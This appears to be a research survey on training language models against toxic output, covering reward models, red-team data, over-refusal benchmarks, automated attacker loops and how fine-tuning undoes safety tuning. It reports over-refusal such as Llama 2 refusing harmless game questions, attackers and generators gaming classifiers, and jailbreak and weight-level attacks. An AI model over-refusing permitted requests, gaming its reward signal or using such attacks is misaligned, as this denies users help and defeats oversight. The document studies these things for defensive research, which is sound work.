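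| Comparisons behind the reward model | Insult | Bare refusal | Alternative note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Insult against bare refusal only | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| All three replies, judged only on harm | 8% | 75% | 17% |
| All three replies, judged on overall quality | 4% | 41% | 55% |

In the second row, the reward model was trained without examples of the alternative note. It scores the note only one point above the insult because both mention the neighbour's nationality. Tuning then makes the note, which is the best reply, rarer than before. In the third row, raters do see the note, but they are asked which reply is more harmful. 60% choose the note over the bare refusal, because the refusal contains nothing to object to. The note becomes the most common reply only in the last row, where 80% of raters prefer it to the bare refusal.

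Bai and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's usual value. In theory, a model trained at that setting would almost always give the reply with the highest reward.

Bai and colleagues collected attacks in a way similar to the middle rows of the table. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data after the first turn contained few good replies to harmful requests. They had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They concluded that their comparisons taught the model what to avoid but little about what to do instead. They recommend having workers pick the better reply, although asking workers to provoke harmful replies but choose harmless ones confused some of them in early trials.

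In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This instruction, used only in the tests, changed the results. The model trained on human helpfulness and red-team comparisons now scored lower on harmlessness late in training, which the researchers attribute to its increasing evasiveness. Its lead over the helpful-only model was also smaller than in their previous study. Harmlessness scores from studies that gave raters different instructions are therefore not comparable.

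The team reported that the model trained on comparisons made by AI was "virtually never evasive", but it developed other habits if trained for too long, such as adding reassurance to its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told the user that they were valued and that it was there to listen. Rewriting the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies seemed to help.

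### Testing one rule at a time

For its chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind broke "harmful" down into specific rules, including bans on threats and on hateful or insulting comments. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes asking raters about each rule separately instead of asking for one overall judgement of harm. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and DeepMind used their conversations to train a rule model that estimated whether a reply broke any rule. It also drew on the conversations for supervised tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts.

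Other participants chose their favorite answer from several, and these choices were used to train a preference model. Reinforcement learning used both models. A bare refusal can satisfy every rule but still score badly on preference, so using both models helps steer the chatbot toward answers that are safe and useful. Developers can also use specific rules to identify the kind of failure an attack exposed, whereas a choice of the "more harmful" reply doesn't record the worker's reason.

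Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often under similar probing, which implies a rate of about a quarter. These rates apply to the rules DeepMind chose and the attacks its participants thought to try.

Sparrow's tuning did not reduce social bias, and it made some kinds worse on BBQ and Winogender. A rule model evaluates one reply at a time, so it misses bias that appears only across many replies. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the models' gender biases still closely followed those of the underlying language models.

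### What the attacks themselves contribute

If a chatbot resists attacks after this kind of tuning, the cause may be the collected attacks, the safety labels, or reinforcement learning in general. To isolate the effect of the attacks, a developer would tune one model on comparisons of replies to attacks and another on the same number of safety comparisons from ordinary conversations, keeping everything else the same. Dinan and colleagues used this kind of control for their detector, as did Wallace and colleagues for textual inference.

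The main chatbot experiments don't isolate the effect of collected attacks. Bai and colleagues found their helpful-only models far easier to red-team than models trained on both helpfulness and red-team data. But the helpful-only models' training data lacked harm labels as well as attacks, so ordinary safety comparisons might have produced much of the same improvement. The experiment that varied the share of red-team data comes closer to isolating the effect because it kept the total number of comparisons constant. However, it measured how well reward models predicted people's choices, not how the resulting chatbots behaved.

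The reinforcement learning runs in *Constitutional AI* all used the same prompts, including the attacks. Comparing the runs can therefore help show how results depend on who or what supplied the labels, but it can't show how much the attacks helped.

Sparrow's developers tested some of the components separately by comparing versions that differed in whether reinforcement learning included red-team conversations as prompts and whether it used the rule reward. This helps separate the effect of practising on attacks from the effect of being rewarded for following rules. But the rule model had also been trained on attacks, so a version that used its reward without red-team prompts still benefited from attack data. The threefold improvement over the original dialogue model is the combined effect of all the components.

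### Over-refusal

If certain words appear mostly in attacks, where refusal is the preferred reply, a reward model may learn to reward refusal whenever those words appear. This leads to over-refusal, where the tuned model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether a model refuses harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones. It contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word that has both a harmful and a harmless meaning, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a historical atrocity. Two of the ten groups concern nonsensical discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request harmful,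 for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Without these, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score.

Röttger and colleagues classified every reply by hand. A full refusal doesn't answer the question, while a partial refusal mixes objecting and answering, for example by objecting and then answering anyway. The table gives results for models from 2023 on the harmless questions. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

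| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. It usually acknowledged that the question was about a game but still refused. Mistral 7B almost never refused harmless questions, but without its safety prompt it also answered the most dangerous ones. GPT-4 did best overall, refusing all but one of the harmful questions. Its main fault was refusing questions about fictional characters' private details.

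Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, and the examples support them. But the test can't show how much of this came from preference tuning, because system prompts also affect refusals. Removing one cut Llama 2's full refusals by almost two-thirds with no change to the model. The totals also don't show whether a model refuses more questions about some demographic groups than others.

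*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models, given 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, nearly solved the older over-refusal tests. Models may have become better at judging context, or developers may have trained them on questions like those in the well-known tests.

Models still refuse harmless queries when given newer kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input with queries that only seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Average refusal rates fell for every model tested when the researchers added a written description of the background. The models had apparently made too little use of the context in the audio, much as Llama 2 had given too little weight to a question being about a game. These rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation,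 because every query in the benchmark resembles a harmful one.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids judging replies by adding up the probability that a model gives to a list $\mathcal{S}$ of stock refusals:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is quick to compute and can detect a small change that would not show up in sampled replies. But it misses refusals that use phrases not on the list, and the list includes "No," and "It is not accurate", which can also begin a direct answer to a question with a false premise.

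### Ways to reduce over-refusal

The most direct remedy is to pair attacks with harmless prompts that use the same words, as XSTest does for testing. People prefer a refusal for the harmful prompt and an answer for the harmless one, so the word "kill" no longer predicts which reply they prefer, and the reward model has to use the rest of the sentence. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data would have included such harmless prompts only by accident, since workers asking for ordinary help had no reason to write requests that sounded dangerous. The pairs also have to cover many subjects. If they cover only computer processes and video games, the model may still refuse questions about religion or sexuality as often as before.

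Another approach keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harm throughout training. A reward model $r$ learns only from judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model $c$ only from judgements of harm. The developer then looks for the language model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the largest average harm the developer will accept. In practice, training can maximise $r - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ when average harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm falls below. In the example of the noisy neighbour, the bare refusal and the alternative note both cost almost nothing, so helpfulness decides between them and the note wins. A single score trained on judgements of harm has no such tie-breaker.

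Separate scores don't help if the cost model reacts to individual words regardless of context. It would assign a high cost to an answer about killing a Python process, and the constraint would push the chatbot to refuse. A limit on average harm also lets a chatbot offset a few terrible replies with many harmless ones, so a developer may need to assign a higher cost to the worst replies.

Developers can also penalise refusal directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes doing this for prompts already known to be harmless. The reward is the average of a helpfulness score from a reward model and a score from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the reply is a refusal. The second score is included because the helpfulness model alone might give a polite refusal a decent score. Someone has to sort the prompts first, and if an attack ends up among the harmless ones,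 the chatbot is rewarded for complying with it.

For harmful prompts, the reward has to favour safe help over a bare refusal, as the revised instructions to raters did in *Constitutional AI*. Benchmarks may not show the improvement. The severity scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* runs from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that shuts the conversation down. A reply that refuses the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative scores 2. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only offers an alternative as a full refusal, which is reasonable for a harmless question because the user should have received an answer. But a chatbot that learns to offer alternatives whenever it is unsure could improve on the severity scale while its rate of full refusals on XSTest stayed the same.

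## Automated attackers and repeated rounds of training

Human red teaming takes many people and a lot of time. More than 350 people worked on the red teams for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and delivered prompts in 14 batches over several months, according to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The developer may change the model before a batch is ready, and attacks written for the old version may miss the new one's faults. A language model can write new attacks whenever the target changes, and it can write far more of them. The 324 workers hired by Ganguli and colleagues produced 38,961 attacks, whereas DeepMind's first experiment with an automated attacker produced half a million questions.

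Automation also makes it easier to test multi-turn conversations and languages other than English, which human teams tend to skip. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025) automated whole conversations in several languages and found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in the usual test with single English messages. Because the two tests differ in both language and length, the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

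A full automated loop works like this:

1. An attacker model writes a large number of prompts.
2. The target, which is the model the developer wants to improve, replies to each one.
3. A classifier or reward model scores the replies for harm.
4. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew harmful replies, so that it writes more like them.
5. The target trains to reply safely to the attacker's prompts, and the loop starts again.

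People still choose the starting prompts and decide what the classifier should count as harmful, but nobody reads most of the results. A scoring error in step 3 can therefore affect the training of both models.

### Questions written by a language model

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a DeepMind chatbot made by prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker was also Gopher. A smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, classified each reply as offensive or not. The researchers trained the attacker but not the target, so the study covers only the first four steps of the loop.

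They tried four ways of producing questions:

- **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures.
- **Few-shot generation.** The researchers added five of those questions to the list as examples, favouring ones that had worked.
- **Supervised learning.** They fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
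- **Reinforcement learning.** They rewarded the attacker for drawing replies that the classifier considered offensive, with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised attacker.

Few-shot generation drew more offensive replies than zero-shot generation, with similar variety. Reinforcement learning drew the most. At the weakest penalty, over 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to repeatedly ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question drew offensive replies.

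The formula for the best solution of the RLHF objective shows why this happens. The attacker's reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Training gave the reward a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$, which corresponds to $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Take two questions that the attacker was equally likely to ask at first, and suppose each always gets the same reply. After ideal training, the odds of the first against the second are

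$$\left(\frac{1-r_2}{1-r_1}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

If $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.5$, the attacker generates the first question 11 times as often as the second at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 43 times as often at $\alpha = 0.3$. The second question nearly disappears from the data, even though it also exposes a fault. Perez and colleagues found that, at $\alpha = 0.4$, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as likely to draw an offensive reply as those paid human adversaries wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

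The automated questions exposed different faults from the human ones. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those generated with reinforcement learning. Automated questions can therefore reveal when a chatbot insults people who ask ordinary questions, a fault that hostile testers may miss. The researchers also traced some bad replies to the training corpus, where one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times. Developers can use such findings to decide what to filter out before the next pretraining run, including text that a general toxicity filter might keep.

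Perez and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot treated groups differently. The attacker generated 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group. The researchers put every group into the same questions and compared the share of offensive replies. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and Caucasians, and favourable about Jainists and Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspected that this bias came from the chatbot's prompt, which seemed to favour minority groups whose values matched those in the prompt.

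This test can find bias against groups the developer didn't think to list, even when no single reply would show it. But the attacker also generated groups such as "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch", and a classifier that reacts to a group's name could create a difference that isn't in the replies. Perez and colleagues recommend using the results only as candidates for human review.

Smaller models showed the same trade-off. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) used a version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters to attack BlenderBot, an open chatbot. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning raised this to 68.91%, but 83% of its lines contained the same sexual word. It had started from few-shot questions, which already used such words often. Another attacker, which started from zero-shot questions,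 stayed much more varied but drew offensive replies only 4.15% of the time. An attacker's early successes can therefore determine which faults it looks for later.

### Four rounds of attack and repair

Ge and colleagues at Meta trained both the attacker and the target. Both started from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. People wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts, including 1,700 for training. In each round, the attacker took prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The target replied, and two reward models scored the replies for safety and helpfulness.

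The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the target on its own best replies. A reply had to score well on both safety and helpfulness, which kept out many bare refusals. In one example, the target refused a request for a tweet about drug users, calling the request a harmful stereotype. The reply scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers left it out.

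The table shows how often the safety reward model classified a reply as unsafe. SafeEval contains held-out prompts from the same writers as the training prompts, and Anthropic's prompts come from its red-teaming data.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
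| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

By round 2 the target had already improved on both fixed tests, but the attacker adapted and did slightly better than before. After that its success fell. The researchers stopped at round 4 because too few attacks worked to provide enough data for another round. They suggest bringing in people or other attack methods at that point. It is unclear from the last row of the table whether the target had become safer by then or the attacker had stopped finding new attacks.

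Updating the attacker helped. When Ge and colleagues used an attacker that was given examples in its prompt but never trained, it drew the fewest unsafe replies and improved the target's safety the least. By round 4, the target's helpfulness scores were only 3% to 4% below those of round 1 on the researchers' own prompts and almost unchanged on a public set. In human ratings on SafeEval, the final model still gave unsafe replies more often (8.0%) than ChatGPT (5.7%) or Llama 2-Chat (4.2%), which had both gone through extensive human red teaming.

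### Harmless examples and disguised requests

The mix of examples also matters. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and replies. Its harmful prompts include both plain and disguised requests. Language models wrote the disguised ones by combining tactics found in real users' conversations with chatbots. The dataset also has harmless counterparts to both kinds, including prompts that look like disguised attacks but ask for nothing harmful.

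The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. They used no repeated rounds and did not adapt the attacks to the model, so the experiment isolates the effect of the examples. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the ToxiGen column gives the share of toxic text about social groups. MT-Bench scores general conversation out of 10.

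| Safety examples added | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Toxic output on ToxiGen | Disguised attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 5.84 |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.29 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 4.5% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.21 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.16 |
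| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 6.06 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 16.6% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 6.08 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 6.15 |

Training on plain requests did little to protect the model against disguised ones, and training on disguised requests left it fairly weak against plain ones. A developer who collects only disguised attacks may end up with a model that still answers plain requests.

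Without harmless examples in its training data, the model trained on disguised attacks refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. XSTest would not have shown this, because it consists of short questions and doesn't measure refusals of harmless prompts that look like attacks. The model trained on both kinds of harmful request refused 10.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, barely more than the 8.8% for the model trained on the full mixture.

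The harmless examples also seem to have reduced toxicity. Adding them to the plain harmful requests cut toxic output from 16.6% to 4.5%, and adding them to the disguised ones cut it from 15.5% to 0.1%. The model may have learned from them how to discuss sensitive subjects decently, which it cannot learn from refusals. The models with harmless examples presumably also trained on more safety data, so the amount of data could explain some of the effect.

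When the researchers instead trained the model on older public safety data, including preferred replies from Anthropic's human comparisons, it still produced toxic text on 56.8% of the ToxiGen prompts. They suspect that the preferred replies were often poor examples to copy, because each only had to be better than the alternative. Such comparisons may therefore be more useful for training a reward model than as demonstrations.

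### Training both sides at once

MART trains the attacker and defender in turns, while newer methods update both continuously. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. As attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to disguise them, or harmless requests to make them look suspicious. As defender, it replies to the rewritten requests. The defender earns a reward if it avoids harm and refuses only the harmful requests, and the attacker earns one when the defender fails.

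The researchers justify the method with a result from game theory. Suppose a bare refusal always scores zero and harmful replies score below zero. The defender can then secure a score of zero by refusing. If one prompt drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker could gain by always sending that prompt. No such prompt exists at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The guarantee assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which the researchers acknowledge is hard in practice, and "safe" means only that the reward model scores the reply at zero or above.

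They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which its developer had already tuned for safety. They also trained some versions on the original model's answers to ordinary requests. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers over GPT-4o's.

| Further training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Attacks from another collection that succeed | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval wins |
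|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary answers | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary answers | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did, but it also made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Adding ordinary answers to the training fixed this but made the model somewhat less safe. With those answers included, self-play still did better than fixed attacks on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting prompts for training, but not on the other collection. Without them, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

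In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and defender models because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. They also object to making one model's loss the other's gain, because the attacker can then win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which exposes no harm.

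Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. For harmful requests, the judge ranks replies that offer safe, related information higher, which should discourage bare refusals. The judge compares pairs of replies because language models are better at choosing between replies than at scoring them consistently. Paulus and colleagues report that their method made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model more resistant to attack while keeping or improving its general ability.

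### Attackers that repeat what works

Automated attackers, like human ones, can keep using one trick against a target that never changes. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though the starting prompts covered many subjects. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The self-play attacks were as varied as if they had used 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

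A changing target isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training the attacker and defender together can work but tends to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also has one model play both roles, acknowledges that the variety of attacks still depends on the initial set of harmful goals and on what the base model can generate. Even 4.6 tactics is a small fraction of the 35 in the scheme Liu and colleagues used.

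*DACE* (2026) describes two remedies. It rewards the attacker for variety as well as success, and it keeps training the defender on a stored pool of earlier attacks, so that the defender can still resist them when the attacker switches to new ones. In its experiments, the attacker in *MAGIC* (2026), another system in which attacker and defender evolve together, collapsed at training step 300, while DACE's kept improving. The comparison comes from DACE's developers, so it needs independent confirmation.

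An attacker can also earn a reward for variety that does little to reduce toxicity. It could ask for the same insult in a hundred different wordings, or cover a hundred subjects without ever mentioning disability. To be useful, the variety has to extend to the groups and kinds of abuse that the target handles badly.

### When the classifier becomes the target

The attacker learns to elicit replies that the classifier flags, whether or not they are harmful. In an extreme case at Apple, described in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues trained a generator to write labelled examples that a safety classifier would get wrong, using the classifier's loss as the reward. The generator soon began to write safe text for the unsafe label and unsafe text for the safe label.

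If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the loss is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$. With the label reversed, the loss is $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$, about 58 times as much. The generator could therefore produce a high loss by mislabeling an easy example instead of finding a hard one. Ilin and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the generated text after the expected improvement failed to appear.

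As with web filters, the rarer real harm becomes, the larger the share of the classifier's flags that are mistakes. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, about 8% of flagged replies are harmless when the target replies harmfully to 20% of prompts. Once later rounds of training have cut that rate to 1%, about 69% of flagged replies are harmless, and the attacker is mostly learning to trigger mistakes. The classifier can also miss a kind of harm entirely. If it can't recognise polite contempt, for example, neither the attacker nor the target will ever train on it.

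MART's results show how far a reward model's scores can differ from human judgement. On SafeEval, unsafe replies fell by 84.7% according to its safety reward model but by 53.7% according to human raters. The reward model rated more of the original target's replies unsafe than people did (31.4% against 17.2%), but fewer of the trained target's (4.8% against 8.0%). The target may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, but some of the gap probably reflects faults that the reward model misses in any fairly safe model. Compared with human raters, it undercounted unsafe replies just as much for ChatGPT, which MART had not trained, and on Anthropic's prompts it still rated more of the trained target's replies unsafe than people did.

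Testing a model with a different judge from the one used in training is a good safeguard. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 using Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard, a separate classifier. This version did better on most safety measures than the one trained with WildGuard, so their gains don't seem to come from exploiting one judge's errors.

### Attacks that were not used in training

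Most of the tests above use prompts that resemble the training data, and improvements shrink when the attacks come from elsewhere. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on all four kinds of example cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's own held-out attacks from 71.0% to 1.7%, and that of a separate collection of human-written attacks from 66.0% to 14.0%. MART's gain was also smaller on Anthropic's prompts than on prompts from its own writers.

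Fixed collections of attacks still give the model an advantage, because the attacks don't respond to its replies. Liu and colleagues tested their models against three automated attackers that they had not used in training. For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the attacker's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for one attacker and from 17.0% to 10.5% for another. Against the third, which plans a conversation over several turns, it fell only from 76% to 66%. This smaller relative gain is unsurprising because training had used single messages, but it matters because people hold conversations with chatbots. A model that resists known attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

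The evidence on toxicity is weaker than these success rates suggest. MART and the self-play studies count many kinds of harmful replies, including help with crimes, so the total could fall without any change in the rate of insults. The ToxiGen results in *WildTeaming at Scale* measure toxic text about groups directly, but they come from one round of supervised training. Perez and colleagues had an automated test for unequal treatment of groups in 2022, but none of these training loops used a similar test as a reward.

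## Whether removing toxic text helps or hinders later preference tuning

Preference tuning, with or without adversarial data, starts from what the model learned in pretraining, so filtering toxic text from the pretraining data could help or hinder it. A model trained on less abusive text should be less likely to produce it, which leaves tuning with less to suppress. But the model may also not recognise abuse well enough to learn to avoid it. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakens toxicity identification, which supports the view that it hinders tuning.

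Both views can be right, since filtering may make a model less likely to produce insults before tuning and also make the tuning less effective. Whether filtering helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the insides of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. They began by finding the parts of the model that produce abuse. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which takes the model's current activations $x$ and adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to them:

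$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each value vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. Its weight, set by $f$, is close to zero when the activations match the key vector $k_i$ poorly and grows as the match improves.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, using about 560,000 labelled comments, to find the value vectors that promote abuse. The classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They picked the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. The best matches promote obscenities or words such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer cut the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to elicit abuse.

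The DPO training data consisted of pairs of continuations to the same sentence. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations unaided and the rejected ones with PPLM steering it towards abuse. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower toxicity to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Across the whole model, the weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. DPO made many tiny changes in the earlier layers, which together moved the activations away from the keys of the toxic vectors, so those vectors received less weight. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic key vectors by ten, so that even a weak match had a strong effect. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

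This result comes from one small model, and the researchers used the same classifier to find the toxic vectors and to steer the rejected continuations, so training pushed against the direction they were tracking. They suspect the changes were so small because of the penalty for diverging from the original model. If so, a weaker penalty might let DPO alter more, but they did not test this.

Later work on a larger model supports this. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) took 426 prompts that Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, would continue with a toxic word, and checked which word each layer favoured. DPO did not change how strongly the layers favoured the toxic words, except in the last three, where the words' average probability fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

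### How safety tuning comes undone

An ordinary user cannot rescale a chatbot's key vectors, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune private ones. Lee and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, in which further fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. Qi and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the user does not intend it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes limited harmful fine-tuning as a significant threat to tuned models and notes that a model can still represent which requests are harmful after it has started to comply with them.

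If tuning only teaches a model to avoid abuse that it can still produce, anything that weakens the tuning can bring the abuse back, which is a reason to filter the pretraining data. In the earlier example, two models insult people 40% and 10% of the time before tuning and 3.4% and 0.6% afterwards. Both look fairly safe while the tuning holds, but if a customer's fine-tuning erases the learned preference, the first model returns to 40% and the second only to 10%.

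How well filtering withstands later training on the removed subject depends on how thorough the filtering is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical content from pretraining corpora, then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, they compared filtering with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representation of a subject. Models filtered by token needed 13 times as much text to recover as models treated with RMU, while models filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much.

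A typical toxicity filter works on whole documents and misses many harmful ones, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU rather than with preference tuning. In addition, a model may relearn insults faster than medical knowledge.

In tests by Coalson and colleagues, DPO gave little protection against GCG, an attack that needs access to a model's weights and searches for a string of text that makes a chosen output more likely. When they added such strings to 100 prompts, Pythia-410M produced toxic text between 39% and 43% of the time, with or without DPO. A version that they had penalised during pretraining for predicting toxic tokens produced toxic text 22% of the time. They did not attack a model trained on a filtered corpus, so the results are stronger evidence of DPO's weakness than of any benefit from filtering.

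### Preference tuning after exposure to 4chan

The main experimental case against filtering comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4. They drew the opposite lesson from Lee's work, arguing that if tuning cannot remove a model's knowledge of abuse, a developer may do better to make that knowledge clear enough for tuning to use.

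Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. If each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length one, so the measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informality, and the model may become stiff as well as polite.

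The researchers trained toy networks with 12 concepts and four dimensions, where the average entanglement cannot fall below 0.43. For most concepts, it was about 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text might store toxicity entangled with other concepts, making it hard to suppress without side effects.

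To look for this in their Olmo models, they trained a linear classifier on each attention head to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts. Heads in the model trained with 25% 4chan data were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those in the model trained on C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of them reached high accuracy. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model and about six in the C4-only model. These differences are modest, and they don't measure how far toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

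The effects of tuning were much larger. Li and colleagues used three kinds of treatment:

- **Prompting.** They told the model to be respectful and unbiased.
- **Training.** They fine-tuned it on general instruction data, or applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of comparisons.
- **Activation steering.** They left the weights alone and, while the model generated text, moved the activations of its 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity.

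The table compares the model trained without 4chan data with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Perspective scored the toxicity of continuations of 3,000 prompts from each test, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss was measured on ordinary web text.

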